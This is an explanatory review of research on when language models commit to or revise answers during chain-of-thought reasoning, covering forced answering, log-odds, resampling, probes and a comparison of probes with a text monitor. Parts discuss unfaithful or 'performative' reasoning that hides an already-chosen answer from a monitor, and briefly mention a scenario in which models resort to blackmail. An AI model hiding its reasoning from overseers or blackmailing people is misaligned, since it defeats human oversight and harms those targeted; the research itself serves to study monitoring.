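# Measuring when language models revise commitments partway through their reasoning

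## Garden-path sentences and changes of mind in a chain of thought

A garden-path sentence is a grammatical sentence whose opening leads readers to an interpretation that a later word rules out. Psycholinguists have long used such sentences to study what readers do with the wrong interpretation and how much of it they keep. A similar question has come up about language models, which often write out their reasoning before they answer and sometimes appear to change their conclusion halfway through.

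A standard example is *While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods*. The verb in the subordinate clause, *hunted*, can take an object or do without one. Because men do hunt deer and no comma follows *hunted*, most readers first interpret *the deer* as its object. But *ran* needs a subject, and the only candidate is *the deer*, so *hunted* has no object. The sentence means that the man was hunting something unspecified while the deer ran into the woods. *Ran* is the disambiguation point, the word that rules out the first interpretation. Giving up the first interpretation for the second is reanalysis.

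Readers often don't fully revise their first interpretation of a garden-path sentence. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, showed people sentences of this kind one word at a time and then asked a single question. Participants were right 95.4% of the time on questions like "Did the deer run into the woods?" but only 37.0% of the time on questions like "Did the man hunt the deer?", where "yes" is wrong because the sentence leaves open what the man hunted. Failed reanalysis cannot explain all of those errors, because some were guesses about what men hunt. The 37% also covers reordered sentences such as *The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted*, which contain no garden path. Replacing the deer with a child, which a man is less likely to hunt, improved accuracy more than reordering did.

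Researchers disagree about what reanalysis consists of. On a serial view, a reader holds one analysis at a time and has to build another when the first fails. On a parallel view, the reader holds several from the start and shifts weight between them. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) states that *ran* literally forces a reanalysis only if the correct structure had a probability of zero for the reader just before that word. If the probability was above zero, the reader has only reweighted. Language models seem to reweight. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, broke down the internal workings of two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, into interpretable features and found features for both readings active at once. So a change of mind in a model is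 probably better thought of as a change in which answer has the most weight than as the arrival of a new one.

### A trace that changes its answer

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes this way before its final answer, and a single chain of thought is called a trace. Early models mostly wrote chains of thought when a user asked for them. Reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning that mainly rewards correct final answers, write them by default, and their traces are longer and less direct. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how a conventional model stops once it has derived a solution, while a reasoning model often reaches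 a candidate answer and then continues, checking it or trying another route.

Suppose a model has to work out how many whole eggs Ana has if she buys four boxes of 12 and breaks five. An invented but typical trace might run:

> Four boxes of 12 make 46 eggs. 46 − 5 = 41, so Ana has 41 whole eggs. Wait, 4 × 12 is 48. 48 − 5 = 43. Ana has 43 whole eggs.

The text resembles the deer sentence, with "4 × 12 is 48" in the role of *ran*, but the model's favoured answer may not have changed. If someone had stopped the model just before "Wait", it might have answered 41, and a few tokens later it might have answered 43. Or perhaps it would have answered 43 at every point, since 4 × 12 is easy, and "46" was an unlucky draw from the distribution. In that case the text contains an error and a correction, but the favoured answer stayed the same throughout. The words are the same in both cases, so reading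 the trace more carefully will not show which one occurred.

### Why a model cannot rewrite its earlier states

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer computes long lists of numbers, called activations or states, layer by layer. Attention lets each position in the text draw information from the states at other positions. In a causal transformer, the kind that generates text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so a token's states do not depend on anything that follows. The model computes these states once, and later tokens can use them but not change them. Running the whole text through the model again would produce the same numbers.

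Ding (2026) explains in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* that a causal transformer has already computed its states for *the deer* when it reaches *ran* in *While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods*. Those states are identical to the ones the same words have in *While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods*, where the deer is the object. *Ran* and the words after it get new states, which can carry the corrected analysis, but the earlier states do not change.

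The architecture alone does not determine which states a model uses when it processes later text. Ding tested this with activation patching, which replaces internal states with those from another input to see what they carry. The abandoned reading, in which *the deer* is the object of *hunted*, tends to influence later sentences. Replacing the states at *the deer* with those from a version with a comma after *hunted* cut that influence to 37% of its original size across nine models, and to almost nothing in the two largest. Replacing the states from *ran* onward left the influence intact, so the models were still using the superseded states at *the deer*.

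It is less clear how much of a corrected analysis the new states encode. Hanna and Mueller found that their two small models neither repaired the old structural features nor built new ones when answering a follow-up question. Ding tested models of up to 70 billion parameters and found that the states after the disambiguation do encode the resolved structure. The difference may be due to model size or method.

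In the egg problem, old states persist because of the architecture. The tokens "46" and "41" keep their states while the model writes "43", and the model cannot erase them. Ding did not test whether later steps of a reasoning trace draw on these states, as later sentences draw on the deer, since the experiments used single sentences and templated statements.

### Commitment, stated revision and internal revision

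To say that a conclusion changed inside a model, a researcher needs a readout, a procedure for getting the model's current answer partway through a trace. One readout is forced answering, which cuts the trace at some step and makes the model answer immediately. Another is a probe, a small classifier that predicts the answer from the model's activations. Different readouts can disagree, so researchers have to specify which one they used when they make a claim about the model's answer.

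A model commits to an answer at the point from which a specified readout of its answer stays on that answer with high confidence. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about pictures, places commitment at the first of five checkpoints from which the final option stays top-ranked, whatever its probability. By that rule, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had settled on its wrong option by the midpoint of its reasoning in 33.8% of its errors. But the top-ranked option may be barely ahead. In the trajectory plotted in the paper, the wrong option takes the lead with a probability of 0.285, so a confidence threshold would put the commitment later.

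An internal revision is a change in a readout's top answer, whether or not it appears in the text. Some changes are momentary. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence and found about three flips per trace that reverted within a few steps on multiple-choice and numerical questions. They count a switch as real only if the new answer holds for several steps in a row, which seems a sensible minimum.

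A stated revision is a passage that explicitly signals reconsideration, for example by opening with "wait". *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a stricter test that requires both an explicit cue word and a material change, such as a rejected hypothesis or a new method. This test excludes a "wait" that changes nothing, but it depends on a judge, usually another language model, to decide which changes are material. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Inherited, Not Invented* that automated judges of revision can reverse the trends that human labellers find, so counts of stated revisions can be wrong even though the revisions are visible in the text.

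Crossing the two kinds of revision gives four cases, here with the egg problem as the example.

| | The favoured answer changes | The favoured answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The text announces a reconsideration | Both: the readout gives 41 before "Wait" and 43 after the multiplication | Stated only: the readout gives 43 throughout, and the trace writes "Wait, let me check that" and arrives at 43 again |
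| The text announces nothing | Internal only: the readout moves from 41 to 43, and the trace goes from "46 − 5" to "Ana has 43" without comment | Neither: the trace multiplies correctly, and the readout gives 43 throughout |

Researchers have reported something close to each of these in real traces, though some cells fit better than others. The clearest case of both is in *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which trained probes on the large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On a question about what a Python 3 command prints, the probe at first favoured the correct answer for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. At step 38 the text began discussing the difference between the two versions, and the text and the probe changed answers at around the same time.

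Models sometimes state a revision without making one, and *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) found a pattern in when this happens. It tracked the probability of the correct answer along each trace and found that this probability tends to jump at one point. A "wait" before the jump usually goes with a real attempt to rework the reasoning, while a "wait" after it tends to re-check an answer the model has already reached. Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern using only the text. In eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, over 90% of the passages following a candidate answer left that answer unchanged. Their method compares written answers, so it would miss a readout that changed in between and then changed back. The most lopsided figures are in *TuringSpace* (2026), which studied models attempting interactive CAPTCHAs. In failed attempts, the models questioned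 their decisive wrong belief at least once 89.4% of the time and gave it up 7.5% of the time. These figures leave out attempts that succeeded because the model corrected itself.

Purely internal revisions are harder to establish. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, altered a number in a correct trace and let the model continue. The model sometimes corrected the error explicitly and sometimes reached the right answer without mentioning any error. The second case may not be a silent change of mind, because the researchers had planted the wrong number and the model may never have favoured the answer that followed from it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used traces the models wrote unaided, and labelled 5.2% of the mismatches they detected between text and readout as silent error correction.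 Their readout follows only the probability of the correct answer, so it can't show which other answer the model favoured before.

The remaining cell includes an odd case. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe of Boppana and colleagues was above 90% on one option from the first step. If the repeated passes count as deliberation rather than reconsideration, there was no revision of either kind.

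Cases like that one raise the question of faithfulness, which is how far the stated reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in this sense. Yee and colleagues use it to mean that the text gives a valid argument for the conclusion, which a trace can do without reflecting the process that produced the answer. Rationalization is reasoning written to support an answer that was determined by something else, such as a hint in the prompt that the trace never mentions. A stated revision with no internal counterpart need not be unfaithful or a rationalization, just as a person who checks a sum and gets the same result need not be pretending to check it.

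### How far the comparison with reading holds

In this analogy, a step of reasoning corresponds to a word, the model's currently favoured answer to the reader's current interpretation, and internal revision to reanalysis. Forcing the model to answer is roughly equivalent to asking the reader a comprehension question. The analogy fails in two ways.

A reader of the deer sentence receives *ran* from outside, whereas a model writes the text it reads. Whatever made "Wait" a likely next token in the egg trace was present in the activations before the model wrote the word, so an internal change may precede the passage that seems to cause it. Sampling is also random, so the same model continuing from the same point might not write "Wait" at all. Resampling accounts for this by having the model continue many times from one point and counting the final answers. *Thought Anchors* (2025) resamples from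 the start of every sentence in a trace.

The analogy is also imperfect because a trace has no given disambiguation point. A psycholinguist builds the sentence, knows that *ran* is the critical word, and has a version with a comma for comparison. In a trace, researchers must find the critical point or create one. Hwang and colleagues find it afterwards, at the steepest rise in the probability of the correct answer, so their definition of the turning point depends on the readout itself. Kou and colleagues create one by copying a series of correct steps and putting one arithmetic error in the copy. They then count how often the model writes a word like "wait" within two sentences of each version. The two versions resemble a garden-path sentence and its control but, as in Yee and colleagues' work, the error is not the model's own.

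Little work has so far applied psycholinguistic methods directly to reasoning traces. The most developed line uses surprisal, the negative log probability of a word given the words before it. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) starts from the idea that speakers spread information evenly to make listening easier, and tests whether good traces do the same from step to step. *The Density of Thought* (2026) reports that choosing the more even traces raised accuracy on a competition mathematics test by 10 to 32%, but that forcing every step toward one density does harm because calculation and explanation need different densities. Both papers use the measure to judge or improve traces, not to detect revisions. Kou and colleagues borrow from historical linguistics, tracking "wait" across successive stages of training as a linguist would track a word across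 centuries of texts.

The closest experiment on explicit corrections is Ding's, which used statements such as *The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday.* In eight of nine models, the withdrawn day continued to bias later predictions toward itself. However, the experimenter wrote both the original statement and the correction. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test, with matched controls, of whether a conclusion that a model reached and then dropped in its own trace has the same effect. Nor does anyone seem to have published such a test for structural priming, the tendency to reuse a recently processed structure, or for any counterpart to regressions, the backward eye movements of readers.

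## Asking for the answer early, step by step

In the deer experiment, each participant answered one question after reading the whole sentence. A question partway through could have changed how the person read the rest. With a language model, researchers can copy the first part of a trace and ask for an answer from the copy without changing the original, so they can force an answer at every step.

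The researcher first lets the model write a complete trace and splits it into steps, usually sentences. The researcher then takes a copy that ends after step 1 and adds the marker with which the model normally closes its reasoning, followed by the opening words of an answer, such as "Therefore, the final answer is". The model completes the sentence, and the researcher records the answer and the probability the model assigned to it. The researcher repeats this for each later step and for step 0, before any reasoning, so a trace of n steps yields n + 1 answers. Datta and colleagues call this series an answer trajectory. An invented trajectory for the five sentences of the egg trace is 43, 41, 41, 43, 43, 43. It contains two internal revisions, and the model states only the second in its text.

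The procedure goes back to Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), who called it early answering in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used a 175-billion-parameter model whose chains of thought averaged four sentences, and measured how often an early answer matched the answer given after the full text. On three sets of school science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time, and early answers seldom matched the final one until the last two sentences. On LogiQA, a logic test, the reasoning changed the answer more often than on any set except AQuA, but raised accuracy by only one percentage point. Lanham and colleagues treated text written after the answer stops changing as post hoc, but noted that post hoc reasoning can still be faithful.

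### The log-odds between two answers

A list of answers doesn't show how close the model came to giving a different one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) track that margin token by token in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* In their main task, a model fills in a five-line template to decide whether the sum of four numbers is even, and the last line has to be "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". At each token before the verdict, they compute the log probability that the model would write the "yes" ending next, S(yes), and the same for the "no" ending, S(no). The difference is the log-odds:

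δ = S(yes) − S(no)

At δ = 0 the two endings are equally likely, and a positive δ means "yes" is more likely. If only these two endings are counted, the probability of "yes" is 1 / (1 + e^−δ), which is 88% when δ is 2 and 12% when δ is −2. The model's own probabilities determine δ exactly, so measuring it requires no sampling or trained probe.

Zhang and colleagues then define three quantities. Answer onset is the first token at which a simple text-matching program can identify the model's verdict. Commitment time is the first token before onset at which δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2, provided that the favoured answer doesn't change again before onset. The lead is the number of tokens from commitment to onset.

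The series below is an invented example for a response whose verdict, "yes", appears at token 43. It shows only every fifth token, but the real measure uses all of them.

| Token | δ | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −2.6 | 7% |
| 10 | −0.9 | 29% |
| 15 | +0.7 | 67% |
| 20 | +2.3 | 91% |
| 25 | −0.4 | 40% |
| 30 | +2.4 | 92% |
| 35 | +1.1 | 75% |
| 40 | +4.0 | 98% |

The series starts firmly on "no". It passes the threshold for "yes" at token 20 but returns to "no" by token 25, so token 20 doesn't count as the commitment. Commitment comes at token 30, and the lead is 13 tokens. The margin falls below 2 at token 35, but the commitment still holds because the rule only requires "yes" to stay ahead.

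Zhang and colleagues ran the measure on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model. The mean lead was 17.4 tokens in the standard task, 19.7 with a reworded prompt and 17.2 when the permitted answers were "affirmative" and "negative". It was 31.1 when the task was to compare two sums. The verdicts came after 37 to 54 tokens on average, so these leads cover a substantial part of each response.

The template probably accounts for much of the lead, so a long lead doesn't show that the model decides long before it says so. In the standard task, the model already states on the fourth line whether the sum is even, and the verdict on the fifth line repeats this. The median lead in that task was 10 tokens, which by a rough count reaches back to about where the model finishes writing the total. In a stricter rerun with tidier templates, mean leads fell to between 3.5 and 4.7 tokens for the three even-or-odd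 tasks and to 13.7 for the comparison task. Zhang and colleagues caution against treating any particular number of tokens as a property of the model.

A model can also commit to a wrong answer. In the comparison task, eight responses settled on a wrong verdict, with a mean lead of 18.6 tokens. So δ tracks the answer the model is going to give, whether or not it is correct.

Commitment time also can't be computed until the response is finished. In the standard task, δ changed sign 4.3 times per response on average. Zhang and colleagues tried a simple live rule that stopped as soon as |δ| exceeded 2 and its last three available signs agreed. The rule matched the eventual verdict in 52% of standard responses, which is about chance. On average, it fired 42.9 tokens before the verdict, which came at token 43.1, so it usually captured the model's guess before the model had added anything up. In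 the rerun, rules that they tuned on separate responses and barred from firing in the first third or more matched the verdict in about 90% to 100% of test responses.

### The commitment boundary

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) apply forced answering to traces that reasoning models write freely, which differ greatly from five-line templates. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B on two sets of competition mathematics problems, a set of logic puzzles and a set of graduate-level science questions. After each sentence, they recorded the forced answer and a confidence, pᵢ. They set a threshold halfway between the confidence with no reasoning, p₀, and the confidence after the complete trace, pₙ.

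A step is a no-guess if its confidence is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, a step is a mid-guess if the forced answer differs from the final one, and a final-guess if it matches. Suppose confidence rises from 0.2 to 1.0 over the egg trace, which puts the threshold at 0.6. A forced answer of 41 with a confidence of 0.7 would be a mid-guess, because the final answer is 43. A forced answer of 43 would be a no-guess at 0.5 and a final-guess at 0.9.

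The commitment boundary is the step with the largest increase in confidence from the previous step, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁. The paper defines pᵢ in two different ways. The main text describes it as commitment to any answer, which the mid-guess stage requires, while an appendix computes it as the probability of the first token of the final answer. The two definitions could place the boundary at different steps if a model first became sure of a wrong answer.

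At most steps on MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's confidence was near either its no-reasoning level or its final level. The largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second-largest. Confidence stayed above the threshold after the boundary in every trace, although words such as "wait" remained about as common as before. Corrupting numbers after the boundary affected the answer much less than corrupting earlier ones. The position of the boundary depended mainly on the model. Gemma typically reached it after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

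Mid-guesses are the closest thing in this work to reanalysis, because each is an answer that the readout favoured with some confidence and later dropped. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's traces with at least one mid-guess averaged 688 tokens, against 306 for traces that went straight to the final answer. Without the confidence threshold, the median length still rose from 252 tokens for traces with no intermediate wrong answer to 893 for traces with four or more. Scalena and colleagues take this as a sign that the model uses the extra text to choose between candidates. That may be right, but harder problems could produce both longer traces and more wrong candidates, and longer traces also have more cuts at which a mid-guess can appear. On AIME 2025, the harder mathematics set, the relationship was not statistically significant.

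Separate traces of the same problem also tended to share mid-guesses. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the median overlap between two traces was 0.71, where 1 means identical sets. So mid-guesses are not just random. Some may be natural wrong answers, and others may be intermediate results that any solution includes. In the egg problem, a model that has just written "4 × 12 is 48" might complete "the final answer is" with 48, even if it would never have stopped there unprompted.

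Other definitions of commitment give quite different results. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) forces answers to arithmetic problems and places commitment at the first cut from which every later forced answer is correct. By that definition, commitment comes near the end of the trace, even where a model can sometimes give the right answer straight away. A single wrong answer late in the trace postpones it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies agents that choose between moving up, down, left and right, with cuts about every 20 tokens. It dates commitment from the start of the final stretch in which the preferred move stays the same. All 1,276 decisions therefore have a commitment, including any in which the preference changed just before the end. The reasoning text showed a commitment to a move in only 753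 of them.

| Work | Where commitment begins | Can a trace have none? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | First token at which the eventual answer leads by 2 in log-odds and then stays ahead | Yes |
| Scalena and colleagues | Step with the largest rise in confidence | No |
| *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* | First cut from which all forced answers are correct | Yes |
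| *The belief-action gap in language model agents* | Start of the last stretch with one preferred move | No |

Findings about when models commit therefore differ partly because studies define commitment differently, and partly because they use different tasks. In long addition, a model may be unable to determine the full answer until it has worked through the digits, while a multiple-choice question allows a good guess at the start.

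### Letting the model continue

Resampling starts from the same cut but samples continuations from the model instead of adding an answer prompt. The result can differ greatly from a forced answer. After "Four boxes of 12 make 46 eggs", a forced answer would probably be 41, but if the model usually catches the slip, 80 of 100 continuations might end on 43. At "Wait, 4 × 12 is 48", the forced answer would then switch from 41 to 43, while the resampled share of 43 would rise from 80% to nearly 100%. Forced answering would count this step as an internal revision, even though resampling would show that the model was already likely to make the correction.

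The continuations have to be sampled randomly. Under greedy decoding, a model always writes the most probable token, so continuing a greedy trace from any point reproduces the rest word for word. Zhang and colleagues point out that getting the same answer every time is then a result of the decoding, not evidence of commitment. Scalena and colleagues decode their forced answers greedily, but the answer prompt departs from the original trace, so the forced answer can differ from the trace's final answer.

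In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) started with one trace per question from GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, and resampled at every token. At each position, they took up to ten tokens with at least a 5% chance of coming next, sampled 30 continuations from each, and weighted the results by the model's probabilities. This gives a distribution over final answers for every position in the trace.

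One question required the model to identify an American actress. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, led until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia". After that, nearly all the probability was on Mia Sara, a wrong answer. Confidence in the answer was about 40% at the first token and close to 100% at the last, so someone who looked only at the end would have seen no sign of the earlier uncertainty. Some shifts in the distribution made less obvious sense, such as one at an opening bracket in a word problem about electricity use.

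A statistical test found at least one abrupt change in 63% of traces on a task of joining the last letters of names, in 27% on school mathematics problems, and in none on a task of tracking coin flips. Bigelow and colleagues, who tested only models, suggest that readers may also reach forks, since a story in which Billy wakes up in a "hotel" creates different expectations from one in which he wakes up in a "hole".

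Resampling at every token takes a lot of compute, about a million tokens per trace in that experiment. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) work at the level of sentences instead. In a test where Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a job candidate, they measured a sentence's effect as the rate of "yes" decisions when the model continued from just after the sentence, minus the rate when it continued from just before. They resampled only once from each sentence but pooled similar sentences from 500 traces per version of the application. Sentences that described the candidate as overqualified, for example, pushed the model toward "no".

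For single traces, they used 100 continuations per sentence. With that sample size, the standard error is five percentage points for a rate near 50% and about seven points for the difference between two neighbouring rates. In a trace with 200 sentences, chance alone would produce a few apparent changes of 15 to 20 points. Forced answering avoids this sampling error when researchers read the answer's probability directly from the model.

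### Why the resampled probability has no expected drift

Resampled probabilities obey a rule that forced answers do not. Choose one answer in advance, say 43, and let Mₜ be the probability that the model ends on 43 when it continues at random from the first t tokens. The next token is w with probability p(w), and after each possible w there is a new probability, Mₜ₊₁(w), of ending on 43. The model can reach 43 only by way of one of these tokens, so

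Mₜ = Σ p(w) × Mₜ₊₁(w), summed over all possible w.

The right-hand side is the average value of M after the next token. Subtracting Mₜ from both sides gives an expected change of zero. A series with this property is a martingale. Bigelow and colleagues use the same average to compute their distribution at each token, though they don't discuss drift.

Suppose that Mₜ, the chance of ending on 43, is 70%. The next token is "48" with a probability of 0.6, which would raise that chance to 90%, or "46" with a probability of 0.4, which would lower it to 40%. The average is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%. The chance will either rise by 20 points or fall by 30, but the expected change is zero.

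The same rule limits how often a confident model can reverse itself. If M starts at 90%, the chance that it ever falls to 30% or lower is at most one in seven. If q is that chance, M's average later value is at most 0.3q + (1 − q), and it must remain 0.9, so q ≤ 1/7. Forced answers have no such limit, so a model could in principle alternate between 41 and 43 at every cut, each time with 95% confidence.

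The derivation assumes that the trace and the continuations come from the same distribution, so both must use the same temperature (the setting that controls how random the sampling is), and nobody may edit the text along the way. Bigelow and colleagues used greedy decoding for their original traces, which breaks the assumption. In the example above, a greedy model always writes "48", so the probability of 43 always rises.

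The absence of drift also doesn't show that a model reasons well, because it follows from the rules of probability and holds even for a model that reasons terribly. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests a property that an ideal reasoner should have, which is that its changes of belief can't be predicted from its starting belief. A second model judged how strongly a text expressed a belief at the beginning and end of its reasoning, on forecasting questions, value-laden questions and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. The changes of belief were often predictable, with models growing surer of whatever they had leaned toward at the start. This doesn't contradict the derivation, because the judge rated expressed confidence, which need not match how often the model would end on a given answer.

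*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) also reports drift, using a different procedure. It prompted OLMO-3.1-32B to write a series of independent solutions within one response, and the early solutions drifted before the series settled. Each solution was part of the context for the next, so these were not repeated samples from the same point.

### Hindsight, filters and the answer prompt

The no-drift result holds for an answer chosen in advance, but researchers often track the answer that each trace eventually gave. Suppose a model ends on 43 in 70% of its traces and on 41 in the other 30%. At the start, the eventual answer has a probability of 70% in the first group and 30% in the second, so the average is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58%. By the end it is 100% in every trace, an average rise of 42 percentage points, even though the average probabilities of 43 and 41 across all traces have not changed.

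This happens at every step. The expected rise in the eventual answer's probability equals the variance of the next value of M, summed over all possible answers, which is never negative. Any random process with a definite ending would therefore produce a curve that climbs toward the eventual answer, so such a curve is weak evidence that the model was working its way toward a conclusion. Researchers can avoid this problem by tracking a fixed answer, such as the correct one or option A, as long as they also keep the traces that ended in other answers.

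Choosing traces by their outcome has the same effect. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues took 20 traces per model from a scenario in which models may resort to blackmail. They chose only traces that ended in blackmail, so its probability had to rise along those traces on average, and the overall rise is uninformative. Comparisons between kinds of sentence can still be informative.

The commitment boundary is the largest rise in a series, so any series that ends higher than it starts has one, even if it climbs almost evenly. Finding a boundary in every trace is therefore uninformative. Scalena and colleagues also dropped traces in which the model was right with no reasoning, and those in which its confidence in the correct answer rose by less than 0.5, so every remaining trace had a large rise to locate. This filter removed the earliest commitments, those at step 0, so the reported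 positions describe only problems on which the reasoning made a difference. The typical commitment across everything a model is asked might well come earlier.

Some of the bimodality may come from the probability scale. If the log-odds of the final answer rise steadily from −7 to 7 in steps of 2, the probabilities are 0.1%, 0.7%, 5%, 27%, 73%, 95%, 99.3% and 99.9%. Six of the eight are close to 0% or 100%, even though the log-odds rise at a constant rate. But the largest rise in probability is only about twice the second-largest, whereas Scalena and colleagues found a ratio of 4.6. A steady climb would need steps of more than 3 in log-odds to reach that ratio, and each step would multiply the odds by over 20. Steps that large are already fairly abrupt, so the ratio is better evidence of a sudden change than the bimodal distribution is.

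The answer prompt poses a different kind of problem because it changes the context in which the model answers. Scalena and colleagues describe it as a soft intervention that pushes a model to commit when it might have gone on deliberating. The prompt's wording can also affect the answer. When Zhang and colleagues compared the full last line of the template with the bare answer words, the two versions favoured the same answer at 89% to 100% of positions, depending on the task. Reading only the first token can make different answers look the same, since 49 and 420 can both begin with the token "4". Scalena and colleagues discarded traces with such collisions, which made up about 9% of traces overall but 57% of Gemma's on AIME 2025.

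A more serious worry is that the model may copy its forced answer from the text. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) gave models correct worked solutions with only the final sentence changed to state a wrong answer. Mistral-7B gave that wrong answer 98% of the time and Qwen3-14B 48% of the time. Similarly, a forced 41 right after "so Ana has 41 whole eggs" may show only that the model can repeat the last result. Some mid-guesses could be copies of this kind. Forced answers from before the text first states a candidate are less open to this objection, though the model may still be working out the answer from the partial solution, as another reader could. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* has one version of a model answer from reasoning that another version wrote, and concludes only that information about the answer is available to the test,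 not that the model has settled on it.

Resampling needs no answer prompt, and some evidence suggests that this matters. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences into traces, the effects on the outcome were close to zero. Replacement sentences that the model had generated from the same context had much larger effects. An answer prompt in the middle of a trace is also text that the model would not have written at that point, and such text can apparently mislead researchers about the effects of the model's own text.

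Using both forced answers and resampling on the same trace would address some of these objections. If the forced answer and the most common resampled answer both switch from 41 to 43 at the same sentence, copying is a less likely explanation, because the resampled model could have corrected what it had written. If only the forced answer switches, the model may have been likely to end at 43 all along. Boppana and colleagues instead compared forced answers with probes, which add nothing to the text.

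## Reading the answer from internal activations

Probes and related tools need no answer prompt, because they use the activations that the model computed anyway while writing the trace.

At a given layer, the model's state at one token is a list of several thousand numbers, h. A linear probe gives each possible answer k a score, wₖ · h + bₖ, which is a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant. It then converts the scores into probabilities. To train the probe, researchers record states from many finished traces, label each state with the answer its trace ended on, and adjust the probe's weights until the scores predict the labels, leaving the language model unchanged. On a new trace, the probe returns a probability for each answer at every token.

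An attention probe bases its prediction on a weighted combination of the states at all the tokens so far. It learns to give more weight to the informative ones. In the egg problem, it might draw mostly on the state at "48" and ignore the one at "boxes". Boppana and colleagues trained their attention probes on traces cut off at random points so that the probes would work at any length.

The logit lens needs no training. A transformer converts its last layer's state into a probability for each possible next token, and the logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer's state. It therefore measures only how likely an answer is as the next token. A low probability for "43" at the end of a sentence may mean that the model isn't about to write a number, rather than that it has a different answer.

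These readings can depend heavily on how activations are converted into tokens. Niall Dalton's *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* used a newer variant, the Jacobian lens, which first adjusts a state for the average effect of the remaining layers. The lens ranked every token in the vocabulary at 30 points just before a carried digit appeared in a trace. The digit that came next had a median rank of 49,591 with the fully trained model's own output stage, but 2 with the output stage of the base model, for which the lens was designed.

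The labels used to train a probe also affect what it measures. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained linear probes to predict whether a mathematics trace would end in a correct answer. After four tokens of reasoning, the probe had an AUC of 0.84, meaning it ranked a random correct trace above a random incorrect one 84% of the time. Part of this came from telling easy problems from hard ones, since the AUC was lower within each group, at 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones. A probe like this can't detect most internal revisions, because it doesn't show which answer the model favours. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction between predicting whether a model will be right and measuring when its preference becomes stable.

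Scalena and colleagues trained a probe on a third kind of label, which marked each step as a no-guess, a mid-guess or a final-guess. A single pass through the trace could then replace up to n + 1 forced answers. Since the labels came from forced answers, the probe presumably makes the same mistakes, such as counting a copied intermediate result as a guess.

### Probe, forced answer and text monitor compared

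Boppana and colleagues compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer partway through a trace: an attention probe, a forced answer, and a monitor. The monitor was the language model Gemini-2.5-Flash, which read the trace so far and either named the answer the trace pointed to or replied "N/A". The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall across 57 subjects, while GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps.

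On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start of the trace, and the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved at more similar rates. To compare these rates, Boppana and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, measured its slope in every 5% of the trace, and averaged the difference between the slopes. An average near zero means that the text reveals the answer about as fast as the readout's accuracy improves.

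| Model and questions | Slope gap, probe and monitor | Slope gap, forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model already confidently favours an answer but the text doesn't reveal it. By their measure, R1's reasoning is highly performative on recall questions and hardly at all on difficult science questions. GPT-OSS shows a smaller difference in the same direction.

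The contrast between the two question sets seems fairly solid because forced answering, which involves no training, produces slope gaps with the same pattern. The probe results alone would be less convincing, since the probes were trained only on MMLU-Redux and poor transfer could have made the GPQA-Diamond probe look uninformed early on.

The size of each gap is harder to interpret. The gap is a difference in slopes, so it would be zero for a probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout. The monitor was also instructed not to solve the question and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, so its delay measures how long it takes for a preference to appear in the text, rather than how soon a knowledgeable reader could predict the answer. Many people could predict R1's answer to an easy recall question before reading any of the reasoning.

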